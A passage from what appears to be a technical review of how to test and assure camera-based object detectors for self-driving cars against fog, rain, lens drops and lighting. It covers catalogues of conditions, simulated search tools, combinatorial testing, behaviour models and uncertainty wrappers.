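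Strictly speaking, the designer then no longer knows whether fog is a known unknown. This makes the detector's performance in fog harder to predict, because a network already trained on images of fog may perform better in it than one that wasn't, although captioned photographs of misty streets are poor preparation for locating each pedestrian. The designer can still measure recall in simulated fog without knowing the training history. It is sensible to treat fog as untested until someone has made that measurement.

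However, the measured recall may overstate the model's recall on new scenes if the test images are public. Makers of pretrained models collect much of their data from the internet, so a model may have been trained on the same images that the designer uses to test it. Test images that the designer has recorded and never published avoid this problem. The same questions arise again with each new version of the pretrained model, even if the driving scenes have not changed.

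Designers sometimes try to guess from a model's behaviour what is in training data they cannot see. Hodge and colleagues reasoned that the language model that wrote their scenarios must have been trained on more program code than data format specifications. They phrased their instructions accordingly and got better results. Such a guess is good enough for writing a prompt, but in an assurance case it would at most justify a further test, because the behaviour could have other explanations. A statement from the supplier about the weather and lighting in its data would be stronger evidence, if the supplier has counted those conditions.

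### What can be said about completeness

A team that has carried out a HAZOP can claim to have considered every combination of its parameters and guide words, and a reviewer can check this claim by going through the grid. In the annotated copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, for example, a few cells contain only the word "MISSING", including one for a light source whose spectrum changes more slowly than expected. Such gaps are easy to find and fill.

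However, the claim covers only the grid, which depends on the model behind it. If nobody had made particles a parameter of the medium, dust might have entered the list only indirectly, through transparency, or not at all. The list also depends on who took part. Zendel and colleagues did not regard their list as final and expected to add entries from tests and from systems in use. By the time of Zendel's dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), it had more than 1,000 entries.

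Combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, are a larger gap. The 947 entries of the original list form 447,931 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more conditions or different parameter values. Many of the pairs make no sense, but the rest are still too many for any team to examine one at a time. Xing and colleagues' ontology includes some relations between elements, such as water making a road surface reflect the sun, so it produces some of the combinations that occur for physical reasons.

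Adee and colleagues warn that their diagram might remain incomplete after many rounds of revision, even when the data no longer contain suspiciously many improbable scenes. A condition they had accepted, such as heavy traffic, might also be a proxy for a third condition that nobody had identified.

An assurance case can therefore state who compiled the list, by what procedure and for which ODD, which of its phenomena the audit found in the training data and how often, and what happened to the entries that nobody could check. The list can't show that no other phenomenon affects the detector. Its length is not evidence of completeness, because splitting "fog" into light, moderate and dense fog adds two entries without identifying a new phenomenon. Comparing lists that separate teams have made for the same system is more informative. If the second team finds mostly what the first one found,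 fewer phenomena are likely to be missing than if the lists hardly overlap, and statistical methods can use the overlap to estimate how many are missing. This works only if the teams are independent, and experts who have read the same standards and driven in the same weather may well overlook the same things.

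## Simulation experiments that search one missing condition for failures

A catalogue and an audit of the training data give developers a list of phenomena missing from the detector's training. For each one, they still need to measure R(g), the detector's recall in a given context. Simulation is the cheapest way to do this, because developers can add the phenomenon to labelled photographs they already have. The hard part is choosing which of the many possible contexts to try.

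### From a catalogue entry to a test

Developers begin by choosing the phenomenon's parameters and giving each one a range. They then measure R(g) on the altered photographs and work out how much recall the detector has lost:

L(g) = R₀ − R(g)

R₀ is the recall on the unaltered photographs. If R₀ is 88% and recall with a certain drop on the lens is 80%, the loss is 8 percentage points. The detector misses 12% of objects even in clear weather, so the drop doesn't cause those misses.

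The ranges strongly affect the result. Langford's brightness factor goes down to 0, which guarantees failures because nobody could find a pedestrian in a black image. A range that stops at 0.7 might produce no failures. The largest simulated drop on a KITTI photograph is about two thirds as tall as the photograph. Ideally, the ranges would come from measurements of conditions in the ODD.

The simplest way to choose contexts is a fixed sweep, which tests every phenomenon at the same few levels. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, applied 59 simulated degradations at five levels each to the 5,000 validation photographs of COCO, a standard collection for object detection. A sweep is easy to repeat and gives every detector the same tests, but the level numbers can be an unreliable guide to severity. Becker and colleagues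 measured how much each level changes the image using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is lower for a stronger change. In one widely used set of degradations, fog at level 1 scores 13.9 decibels and Gaussian blur at level 5 scores 20.8, so by this measure the mildest fog alters the image more than the strongest blur. Frost is slightly weaker at level 4 than at level 3. If an assurance case includes the claim that a detector "tolerates level 3", it therefore has to give the parameter values as well.

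A sweep can also miss a weakness that lies between two levels. Random sampling avoids this, but it finds rare failures slowly. If the detector fails in 0.5% of the parameter range, 100 random contexts have a 39% chance of including at least one failure, and 500 have a 92% chance. A guided search uses the results so far to decide which context to try next.

### How Enki searches

Enki, Langford's program for guided search, represents each context as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each parameter. Horizontal position in a KITTI photograph ranges from 0 to 1,241 pixels, so a drop centred at 620 pixels gets 0.5 for that parameter. A drop of the maximum radius gets 1 for its size.

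To test a context, Enki adds it to a sample of the training photographs and records how the network behaves, again as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The list contains an F-score for each class of object, which combines recall with precision (the share of reported objects that are really there). It also contains the neuron coverage (the share of the network's neurons that become active) and a pattern with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one.

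The search imitates evolution. It starts with ten random contexts and runs for 50 generations. In each generation, Enki picks parents in small tournaments that favour unusual behaviour, joins the beginning of one parent's list to the end of another's, and occasionally changes a number slightly. It then tests the new contexts and compares their behaviour with an archive of up to 50 earlier contexts. A context enters the archive if its behaviour is novel enough, and when the archive is full, Enki discards the contexts that add least to its variety. At ten contexts per generation, the search runs about 500 tests, compared with the 578 million possible drops on a KITTI photograph.

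The novelty score is the mean distance from the new behaviour to the most similar ones in the archive:

novelty(p) = (‖p − p₁‖ + … + ‖p − pₖ‖) / k

Here p is the behaviour under the new context, p₁ to pₖ are the k nearest archived behaviours, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance. Langford uses k = 3. For example, suppose the behaviour consists only of recall and neuron coverage, and the archive holds four contexts. One new context gives the behaviour (0.5, 0.5) and another gives (0.8, 1.0).

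| Archived behaviour | Distance from (0.5, 0.5) | Distance from (0.8, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| (0.8, 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| (0.9, 1.0) | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| **Mean of the three smallest** | **0.40** | **0.19** |

The context with behaviour (0.5, 0.5) is more novel, so Enki ranks it higher. It would get the same score if its drop looked almost identical to one in the archive, because the score depends on effects, not appearance.

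Enki searches for contexts that produce varied behaviour, rather than only the lowest recall. A search for the lowest recall tends to settle on one kind of failure and return many near-copies of it. It can also get stuck at a context that is worse than its neighbours but far from the worst overall. Searching for variety finds different kinds of failure and keeps harmless contexts too, so developers can see where failures begin. In one raindrop search, Langford found that after 30 generations, large drops towards the centre of the image produced the widest spread of behaviour.

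However, the archive is deliberately spread out, so the average recall over its contexts does not estimate recall in rain. To estimate that, developers would need to sample drops as often as they occur on the road. The activation pattern may also have too much influence, because it has an entry for every neuron, and in a plain distance those entries can outweigh the handful of F-scores. If they do, the contexts would vary more in which neurons respond and less in which objects the network misses.

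### Results on CIFAR-10 and KITTI

Langford ran Enki on the CIFAR-10 classifier and the KITTI detector with raindrops, reduced brightness, reduced contrast, and all three together. Langford built one test set by applying the resulting contexts to the test photographs, a second from random contexts, and a third with the method from *DeepTest* (2017). DeepTest transforms driving images to raise neuron coverage, by analogy with software tests written to execute as many lines of code as possible.

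Enki's tests were the hardest in every case. The table shows how many percentage points lower the network scored on them than on the other two sets.

| Phenomenon | CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with DeepTest | CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with random | KITTI recall, compared with DeepTest | KITTI recall, compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrop | 16.9 | 17.9 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Brightness | 50.3 | 52.8 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
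| Contrast | 44.6 | 48.4 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| All three | 37.6 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 4.9 |

The raindrop figures are the most informative. The 50-point differences for brightness on CIFAR-10 are probably due in large part to the brightness range, since a search for varied behaviour would tend to try nearly black images, where the classifier can only guess. A raindrop leaves most of a KITTI photograph unchanged, so a further loss of 7 points there is harder to dismiss.

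DeepTest did particularly badly on brightness and contrast. On KITTI, its tests were about 3 points easier than random ones for brightness and about 5 points easier for contrast. Langford's explanation is that a dark or grey image carries a weaker signal and activates fewer neurons, so coverage and accuracy fall together, and a search for high coverage moves towards easy images. With raindrops, coverage hardly changed between contexts and did not correlate strongly with accuracy.

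Langford states that each experiment had at least ten trials, but the published statistics imply fewer for most comparisons. In a paired t-test, t equals the mean difference divided by its standard deviation and multiplied by √n, which gives

n = (t × standard deviation / mean)²

For KITTI raindrops compared with DeepTest, this gives (13.78 × 1.20 / 7.37)², or about 5 trials. By the same calculation, the CIFAR-10 comparisons had 9 or 10 trials and the KITTI comparisons had 4 to 6. Five trials are enough to support a 7-point difference that varies by only about a point between trials. The 1-point advantage over DeepTest on combined phenomena comes from four trials and is too small to matter much in practice.

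### Retraining on what the search finds

Langford also used the archived contexts to train new copies of each network. About half the training photographs had a simulated context, from either Enki or random sampling. Both kinds of retraining improved accuracy and recall on the simulated tests.

To compare the networks more closely, Langford used a robustness score for each photograph x:

ψ(x) = 1 / max D(P(x), P(x′))

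P(x) is the network's output for the clean photograph, and P(x′) is its output after a context is added. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the maximum is over all contexts in the test. A higher score means even the most disruptive context changes the output little. But a network that gives the same wrong answer every time would also score well.

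On CIFAR-10, networks retrained with Enki's contexts scored 2.7 to 5.0 higher than the original network, depending on the phenomenon, and 0.5 to 1.7 higher than networks retrained on random contexts. On KITTI, the gains were 1.2 to 5.8 over the original network and 0.7 to 2.4 over retraining on random contexts. Judging by the statistics, the CIFAR-10 comparisons used five to seven trials each and the KITTI comparisons only two to five, with two for each raindrop comparison.

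Those two comparisons are also hard to reconcile with Langford's description of the original networks as the least robust. The network retrained with Enki's drops scored 1.19 higher than the original and 2.38 higher than the one retrained with random drops, which would make random retraining worse than none. With two trials per comparison, either figure could be far from the true difference.

Some of the tests used contexts from Enki's archive, which also supplied the training images, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with those drops. Langford suggests varying the contexts slightly during training to reduce this effect, but didn't do so in order to keep the comparison between methods fair. There is decent evidence that training a detector on a simulated phenomenon helps it handle the same simulated phenomenon, but much weaker evidence that Enki's contexts make better training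 material than random ones.

### Newer detectors

Langford's classifier is a ResNet-20, a design from 2015, and the detector is a RetinaNet, from 2017. More recent detectors are more accurate on clean images, but they still lose accuracy under conditions missing from their training.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports tests of YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on COCO photographs with simulated damage. All four got steadily worse as the damage increased. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured real-world losses of up to 62.9% at night for detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes.

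*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tests YOLO models that detect drones. It pairs each simulated scene with an identical one in clear weather, so a difference in results can only come from the weather. Snow and fog caused the largest increases in missed drones, while the share of false detections hardly changed. Rain had a moderate effect and falling leaves almost none. If detectors on cars behave the same way, fog would cause them to miss objects without producing any obviously wrong output that could serve as a warning.

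Retraining also helps. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), three sizes of YOLO11 scored higher in simulated fog when their training included foggy images, and their scores varied less with fog density. Using software to remove fog from the images before detection also helped models trained only on fog-free images, but they still scored lower than in clear weather.

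These newer experiments mostly measure average performance at fixed levels or in fixed scenes. They confirm that the problem persists and that training can reduce it. They don't establish whether a search like Enki's would beat random sampling on a current detector by as much as it did on Langford's detector.

### One noise limit or several

A sweep can also vary the driving situation. *When and How Severely*, the study of sensor noise and planned paths, does this for Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that turns camera images into a path and a written explanation. Two NVIDIA employees ran the model on 1,996 recorded clips, applying eight disturbances separately to each clip: four levels of noise (σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70), two levels of fog, one darkening and one brightening.

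The limit for each driving situation was the highest σ at which the average path error stayed below 1.15 times its value without noise. For all clips together, the limit was 50. Among the six situations with at least 30 clips, it was 70, the highest level tested, for passing, turning right, stop signals and intersections. It was 50 for lane keeping and following another vehicle. The suggested reason is that a traffic light has high contrast and remains visible through noise, while judging a distance or a lane boundary depends on finer detail.

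The evidence for the four higher limits is uneven. When the researchers randomly resampled the clips 10,000 times, the limit came out at 70 in 97.5% of the samples for right turns and 86.6% for passing, but in only 56.2% for stop signals and 58.0% for intersections. The right-turn result is based on only 40 clips, in which the error fell as noise increased. The paper attributes this to the small sample. The overall limit also narrowly missed being 70. Over the clips with a known driving situation, the average error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre above the maximum allowed, 2.209 metres. The researchers tested no level between 50 and 70.

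Failures can be rarer but more severe where the limit is higher. Across all eight disturbances, 11.8% of the stop-signal cases in which the model's explanation changed fell into the two most severe bands of path deviation, compared with 2.9% of such cases in lane keeping. Severity here is the distance between the paths with and without the disturbance, because the data contained no collisions or near misses.

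Setting separate limits for each situation is sensible, because an overall average can hide both weak and strong situations. These limits need testing at finer noise levels and on a second model before a manufacturer could rely on them. They also apply only to noise. Fog did the most damage at stop signals and during passing maneuvers, two of the situations that tolerated noise best.

### When phenomena occur together

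Most of these experiments add one phenomenon at a time, but rain often comes with poor light, and a wet lens at night picks up glare. Suppose a catalogue has ten phenomena, each with five levels, one of which is "absent". Testing them one at a time takes 41 settings, including the clean one, while testing every combination takes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. With Langford's 1,108 test photographs and a detector that processes 100 images a second, the 41 settings would take about eight minutes and every combination would take more than three years.

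Developers could skip testing combinations of disturbances if they could calculate the results from separate tests. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) gives the rule for disturbances that act independently, which is to multiply the success rates. If a network is right on 90% of images under one disturbance, 80% under another and 70% under a third, it should be right on about 50% under all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504).

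If a detector already misses objects in clear weather, multiplying its recall rates under each condition counts those misses more than once. A better prediction multiplies clean recall by the share of it that remains under each condition. If recall is 88% on clean images, 80% with a drop on the lens and 77% in poor light, the combined prediction is 0.88 × (0.80/0.88) × (0.77/0.88), or 70%. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.77 gives 62%, which would make a measured recall of 70% look better than expected, even though it is what independence predicts.

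The actual combined loss can be smaller or larger than the rule predicts. It is smaller if a drop and poor light both hide the same small, distant pedestrians. It is larger if the detector can handle a blurred outline or a faint one but not an outline that is both. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) describes tests of blur and noise on three detectors. Scores were lowest when both were severe, and well below the scores for either alone. This confirms that combinations are worth testing, but it doesn't prove an interaction, because independent effects would also add up to a lower score.

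Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *TESTNAV*. They ran an image classifier on all 1,296 combinations of four disturbances (speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation), each at six levels. They looked for settings that greatly reduced accuracy while keeping the image close to the original, which addresses the problem of nearly black images. A setting qualified if no other setting did at least as well on both criteria and better on one. Of the 27 settings that qualified, only nine involved a single disturbance. With a different measure of closeness, 27 settings again qualified, and only four involved a single disturbance. Testing one disturbance at a time would therefore have missed 18 of the 27 settings under the first measure and 23 under the second.

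Guided search helped moderately in this larger space. Averaged over the whole run, the TESTNAV search had found about 70% of the 27 settings, and a random order about 51%. Searches for the greatest loss alone did worse than random because they went straight to images damaged beyond recognition. Searches guided by neuron coverage had mixed results. One refined version eventually found 90% of the settings, and another found just under half. Across the image, language and code tasks in the study, TESTNAV had to try between 36% and 89% of all combinations to find every qualifying setting, and savings on that scale would not make 9.8 million settings manageable.

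Langford's combined tests suggest the same difficulty. Brightness, contrast and a raindrop together have six parameters, and about 500 tests cover six dimensions more thinly than one or four. This may be part of why Enki's lead over DeepTest on KITTI shrank to one point.

### Reducing the number of combinations

Software testers' standard answer to this problem is the covering array, a short list of tests in which every combination of values for any t parameters appears at least once. For example, if rain, fog and glare can each be present or absent, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair: none present, rain with fog, rain with glare, and fog with glare. For any two of the phenomena, these tests include both, neither, and each without the other. With ten phenomena at five levels each, covering all pairs takes at least 25 tests, and a few dozen are enough.

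*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies of real software in which combinations of two to four inputs revealed more than 90% of failures. Those studies covered conventional programs, where a fault is often in a branch that runs only when certain conditions coincide. A neural network has no such branches, so there is less reason to expect the same pattern. The paper recommends adding random tests, because a failure may require more conditions at once than the tests combine.

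*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that continuous parameters must first be divided into a finite set of values, which leaves gaps between the tested values, as a fixed sweep does. A single test result is also harder to interpret than in ordinary software, because a detector misses some objects in every setting. When ten phenomena vary at once, low recall does not show which pair was responsible.

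A list that covers all pairs may also miss failures. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that the guarantee depends on how testers define the parameters. Treating the kind of disturbance and its level as separate parameters allows a shorter list, but the list then covers less. The study therefore runs a complete set of combinations and counts the failures that a shorter list misses. For a new detector, a developer could do the same with three or four phenomena before trusting a short list for ten.

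TestifAI instead tests each disturbance alone and in every pair, then trains a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the success rate for combinations of three or more. The forest uses only the disturbance levels, not a camera image. With three disturbances at six levels each, there are 216 settings, of which TestifAI runs 91 and predicts the other 125. It also stops each test once the result has settled. Across five tasks, this saved roughly 60 to 80% of the computation, and the error in the average success rate was under 7%.

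One task ran YOLOv11 on 1,000 driving images with changes in scale, contrast, position and brightness. Its results were among the easier ones to predict, perhaps because some combinations of changes had little effect. Predictions were least accurate when all four changes were strong, with errors of up to 11 percentage points. A detector is also most likely to fail in these settings, so a safety engineer would want to run at least some of them.

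The clean setting, the single phenomena and the pairs come to 761 settings for the catalogue of ten phenomena, which is a feasible number to test. But Arif, Botoeva and Hartung checked predictions for at most four disturbances at once, and none of the four in the driving task was weather. They warn that the predictions can be wrong when three phenomena interact in a way that no pair reveals, and suggest running a modest number of three-way tests to improve them. Knowledge of the weather can shorten the list further. Heavy snow and windblown dust seldom occur together, and the order in which to apply the transformations is usually clear. Fog, for example, goes into the image before a drop, because the fog is in the air and the drop is on the lens.

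## Experiments with models that predict how a perception component will behave

Simulation shows which contexts of a phenomenon lower a detector's recall. A car can use these results only if it can identify its current context, and no onboard instrument measures the radius of a drop on the lens. A behaviour model therefore has to work from the camera image alone.

### What a behaviour model takes in and gives out

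Langford's behaviour models have one input and two outputs:

B(x′) = (ĝ, c)

The input x′ is an image that may contain the phenomenon. The estimate ĝ describes the context, such as the position, radius and blur of a drop, and c is a behaviour category. The model needs neither the clean photograph nor the correct labels, which do not exist for an image the camera has just taken.

Each model covers one named phenomenon, because almost everything in it depends on that phenomenon. A fog context has two parameters, a raindrop context four and a lens-flare context seven. A raindrop model has no output for fog density, but given a foggy image, it would still return one of its usual categories, because its last layer always assigns them probabilities that sum to 1. Each model is also specific to one detector, so developers have to rebuild it whenever they retrain the detector.

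### The specification for rainfall

Enlil, Langford's program for building behaviour models, starts from a specification that the developers write. For rainfall, they give a range for each of four parameters: angle (45° to 135°), density (0 to 1), intensity (0 to 1), and a seed (0 to 100), which sets the random pattern of streaks. They also state what to measure (precision and recall), how to run the simulator and the detector for a given context, and how to sort the results into categories. Langford used the same three categories for every phenomenon.

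| Category | Short name | Effect on recall over a set of validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Expected object misdetection | General loss | Overall recall falls by more than 5% |
| Expected pedestrian misdetection | Pedestrian loss | Overall recall falls by no more than 5%, but recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1% |
| Expected successful detection | Harmless | Neither fall occurs |

For example, the KITTI detector has a clear-weather recall of 88% overall and 70% for pedestrians and cyclists. Rain that lowers overall recall to 80% counts as a general loss, whatever happens to recall for pedestrians and cyclists. If overall recall drops only to 86% but recall for pedestrians and cyclists drops to 67%, the rain counts as a pedestrian loss. Rain counts as "harmless" if it makes little difference to recall, even though the detector still misses nearly a third of pedestrians and cyclists.

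The limit for pedestrians is tight. Among 500 pedestrians, a fall of one percentage point amounts to five people, so different validation photographs could move some contexts into another category.

A category also describes a context's average effect over many photographs. Suppose a small drop barely changes recall over the validation set but covers the only pedestrian in the current image. The correct category for that drop is still "harmless", so a behaviour model that returned it would count as accurate even if the car failed to detect the pedestrian.

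### Collecting equally many contexts for each category

If developers draw contexts at random, some categories end up with very few examples. The largest random set for KITTI fog had about 19 contexts with a general loss and 6 harmless ones for every context with a pedestrian loss. A network trained on such a set can score well even if it fails to recognize the rare category.

Enlil therefore runs a separate evolutionary search for each category. Its novelty search works like Enki's, except that it looks for varied contexts with the same effect on the detector rather than for varied effects. It discards every context outside the target category and includes the contexts' parameters when measuring how different two contexts are. For example, the harmless archive for raindrops should end up with drops of many sizes and positions that all leave recall almost unchanged.

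Langford tested this on photographs from KITTI and from the Waymo Open Dataset, a second public collection of driving data. Most of the photographs in both show clear weather. The table shows how many contexts each method has to try before it obtains 400 in each category, or 1,200 in total. The figures for random sampling are projections from the proportions Langford observed.

| Phenomenon | KITTI, Enlil | KITTI, random | Waymo, Enlil | Waymo, random |
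|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1,691 | 15,285 | 1,437 | 3,650 |
| Lens flare | 1,431 | 6,286 | 1,409 | 24,233 |
| Raindrop | 1,428 | 2,712 | 1,421 | 8,103 |
| Rainfall | 1,581 | 8,581 | 1,473 | 4,362 |

For KITTI fog, Enlil needed about a ninth as many contexts. The reduction ranged from a factor of about 2 for KITTI raindrops to 17 for Waymo lens flare. But Enlil added about an hour of computing time per trial on one workstation, which is acceptable for work that developers do before the car is on the road.

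The proportions in the random sets do not measure how dangerous each phenomenon is on the road. About 19 in 21 random rainfall contexts for KITTI caused a general loss, but the random draws spread density and intensity evenly from zero to the maximum, and real rain may well be light more often than that.

### Four sub-networks and two stages of training

The behaviour model is itself a neural network, made up of four smaller networks in sequence. The first separates the disturbance from the rest of the image. The second reduces the disturbance to a list of features, and the third uses those features to estimate the context's parameters. The fourth maps the estimated parameters to a category.

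Langford first trains the last sub-network alone to learn which category belongs to which context. Its weights then stay fixed while the whole network trains on altered photographs. This second stage reduces the mean squared error between the estimated and true parameters and ignores the category. Langford chose this order so that the features would describe the drop or the fog itself, not just whatever happens to separate the categories.

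One advantage is that an engineer can check the intermediate result. If the model predicts a general loss because of a large drop in the middle of the image, the engineer can check the image for the drop. A disadvantage is that mean squared error gives equal weight to equal errors in different parameters. On a common scale, an error of 0.1 in a drop's blur counts as much as an error of 0.1 in its radius, though the radius may affect the category more. The rest of the scene also has no direct influence on the category, because the last sub-network receives only the parameters and has no information about where the pedestrians are.

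### Accuracy on simulated weather

Langford trained behaviour models on sets of 300, 600 and 1,200 contexts and tested them on separate photographs with random contexts. The next table shows the results for the largest sets. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of contexts in each category that the Enlil model classified correctly, and the last column gives the mean for a model trained on random contexts.

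| Images and phenomenon | General loss | Pedestrian loss | Harmless | Mean | Mean, random training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 98.5 | 90.1 | 76.4 | 88.3 | 63.4 |
| KITTI, lens flare | 85.0 | 75.3 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 70.0 |
| KITTI, raindrop | 89.3 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 |
| KITTI, rainfall | 89.7 | 73.3 | 27.3 | 63.4 | 57.6 |
| Waymo, fog | 97.8 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
| Waymo, lens flare | 80.4 | 40.3 | 80.3 | 67.0 | 51.4 |
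| Waymo, raindrop | 77.0 | 52.8 | 88.4 | 72.8 | 63.3 |
| Waymo, rainfall | 82.1 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 59.6 | 49.4 |

The mean gives each category the same weight, so blind guessing would score about 33%. Enlil's models did better than the models trained on random contexts in all eight cases. Most of the advantage comes from pedestrian losses. In KITTI fog, the Enlil model recognised 90.1% of them, while the random model recognised none. Waymo fog is an exception, because the random model recognised more of the pedestrian losses (88.2%) and Enlil led only by recognising more harmless contexts.

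With small training sets, random sampling could produce a useless model. After training on 300 random raindrops for Waymo, the model recognised 99.9% of harmless drops and none from the other two categories. About 77% of random drops in that experiment were harmless, so a model that always returned "harmless" would have roughly that accuracy. A single accuracy figure in an assurance case could therefore conceal that a behaviour model never predicts a failure.

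The experiment compares two ways of choosing contexts, and Enlil's is clearly better when the number of contexts is fixed. It does not test the usual simple remedy for unbalanced data, giving rare examples more weight in training. Reweighting might close some of the gap, though it can't add variety that the random set lacks.

### False alarms and missed failures

Suppose a car slows down whenever its behaviour model predicts a loss of either kind. The model's errors are either false alarms in harmless contexts or missed failures, where it classifies a harmful context as harmless.

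The KITTI rainfall model recognised only 27.3% of harmless contexts, so it would raise a false alarm in the other 72.7%. More training contexts hardly helped, as the model recognised 26.5% with 300 contexts and 26.6% with 600. Langford doesn't explain the weakness. Part of the reason may be that only about 1 in 21 random rainfall contexts was harmless, so harmless contexts occupy a small part of the parameter range and a small error in density or intensity puts the estimate outside it. The model must also estimate the seed, an arbitrary number that probably has no simple relation to the rain's appearance.

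The table counts only exact matches as correct, so the rate of missed failures is harder to read from it. Mistaking a pedestrian loss for a general loss counts as an error, even though the car would still slow down. The rainfall model therefore missed at most 10.3% of general losses and at most 26.7% of pedestrian losses.

How much the errors matter depends on how common harmful rain is. Suppose 1,000 rainy images contain 900 with harmless rain, 50 with a general loss and 50 with a pedestrian loss:

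| Alarm rule | False alarms, out of 900 | Missed failures, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm whenever it rains | 900 | 0 |
| With the error rates of the KITTI rainfall model | 654 | up to 18 |
| With the error rates of the KITTI raindrop model | 105 | up to 16 |

With the rainfall model, at least 87% of alarms would be false. An ordinary rain sensor that raises an alarm whenever it rains would produce more false alarms but miss nothing, so the rainfall model offers little advantage over it. A model as accurate as the raindrop model would remove most of the false alarms, but developers would have to decide whether that is worth up to 16 missed failures.

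False alarms reduce safety as well as convenience. A car that brakes for no visible reason can surprise the driver behind. If the car hands over control instead, drivers who have taken over many times in harmless drizzle may react more slowly when there is real danger. The makers may also raise the alarm threshold in response, which reduces false alarms but causes more missed failures. Langford reports only the categories and does not show how the two errors change with the threshold. A developer would need that information to set the threshold sensibly.

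The model has the opposite problem with Waymo lens flare. It recognised 80.3% of harmless flares but only 40.3% of those that caused a pedestrian loss. If it classified most of the harmful flares it missed as harmless, the car would often continue at full speed during them.

All of these figures come from simulated weather. Langford also gave the raindrop model two Waymo photographs with real drops on the lens. The model detected the drop in both and predicted that objects might be missed. Langford reasonably presents this as a proof of concept, but two chosen examples can't provide an error rate, and neither shows whether the model would recognise when a real drop is harmless.

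### Uncertainty wrappers

Enlil's model returns a category without a guarantee of how often that category is wrong. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed a design that provides one, and a group at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, has developed it since. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate program around a perception component. For each output of the component, it returns an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong.

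*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes the parts of a model that predicts how a perception component will behave. One part measures quality factors, which are conditions such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens that make the input harder to interpret. It can use a rain sensor or a small network trained to recognise rain. A decision tree then assigns the current case to one of its leaves through a series of questions about these factors, such as whether it is raining heavily and whether it is dark. Another part checks whether the component is being used where its makers intended, for example by comparing the GPS position with the borders of the country the component was built for.

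Developers build the tree from examples in which they know whether the component was right. They then run a second set of examples through it, which must be new and must represent the conditions of use, and count the errors in each leaf. Suppose 1,000 of these examples end up in the leaf for heavy rain in daylight, and the component is wrong on 5. The observed error rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be higher. The wrapper therefore uses the error rate p that solves

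P(at most 5 errors in 1,000 cases, given p) = 0.05

The solution is about 1.05%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing so few errors would be below 5%. The wrapper returns 1.05% for every later case that reaches this leaf.

The bound depends on the amount of data and the chosen confidence as well as the component. With 1 error in 200 cases, the observed rate is again 0.5%, but the 95% bound is about 2.35%. With 5 errors in 1,000 cases and a confidence of 99.9%, the bound is about 1.64%. *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, a poster by Kläs and Jöckel, gives an example in which a component recognises a speed limit of 50 in three situations, with bounds of 0.2%, 1.7% and 100% at 99.99% confidence. The component gives the same answer each time, but a bound of 100% provides no grounds for relying on it. A bound of 0.2% at that confidence requires about 4,600 cases with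 no errors.

A wrapper can cover combinations of phenomena, such as rain at night, if enough examples reach the relevant leaf. People can also read the tree much more easily than Enlil's network. But someone has to name each factor and provide a way to measure it. A wrapper with no factor for dust would put a dusty scene in the same leaf as a clear one and give it the same low bound.

The tree has sharp boundaries too. If it splits cases at a pedestrian distance of 15 metres, the estimated uncertainty can jump between 14.9 and 15.1 metres, although the image hardly changes. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives with a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. All five softened the jumps. Random forests, which average many trees, gave the most promising predictions, but they were also slower to run and harder to interpret.

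### Traffic signs in simulated weather

The most detailed wrapper results come from Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They used 1,307 series of photographs of German traffic signs, each with 29 or 30 images taken from a car approaching the sign. They added nine simulated quality deficits to these images: rain, darkness, haze, natural and artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. For the calibration and test images, they based the combinations of deficits on German weather records and street maps, so heavy rain and low sun should appear about as often as they do on German roads. This is an improvement over drawing each parameter evenly from its range.

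The decision tree had a maximum depth of eight, every leaf had at least 200 calibration images, and the bounds had a confidence of 99.9%. The network misclassified 7.89% of images when it classified each one separately. Groß and colleagues then took a majority vote over the network's classifications of the same sign so far, using up to ten images. This lowered the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% at the tenth image.

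They also extended the wrapper with factors drawn from the series of images, such as how many earlier images had led to the same answer. The extended wrapper's lowest bound was 0.72%, and 65.9% of cases qualified for it. The ordinary wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high, and just over half as many cases qualified for it.

Groß and colleagues judged the estimates overall by the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer), so lower is better. The table's comparison with a constant estimate is derived from their error rates. A wrapper that always returned the average error rate would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish good images from bad ones.

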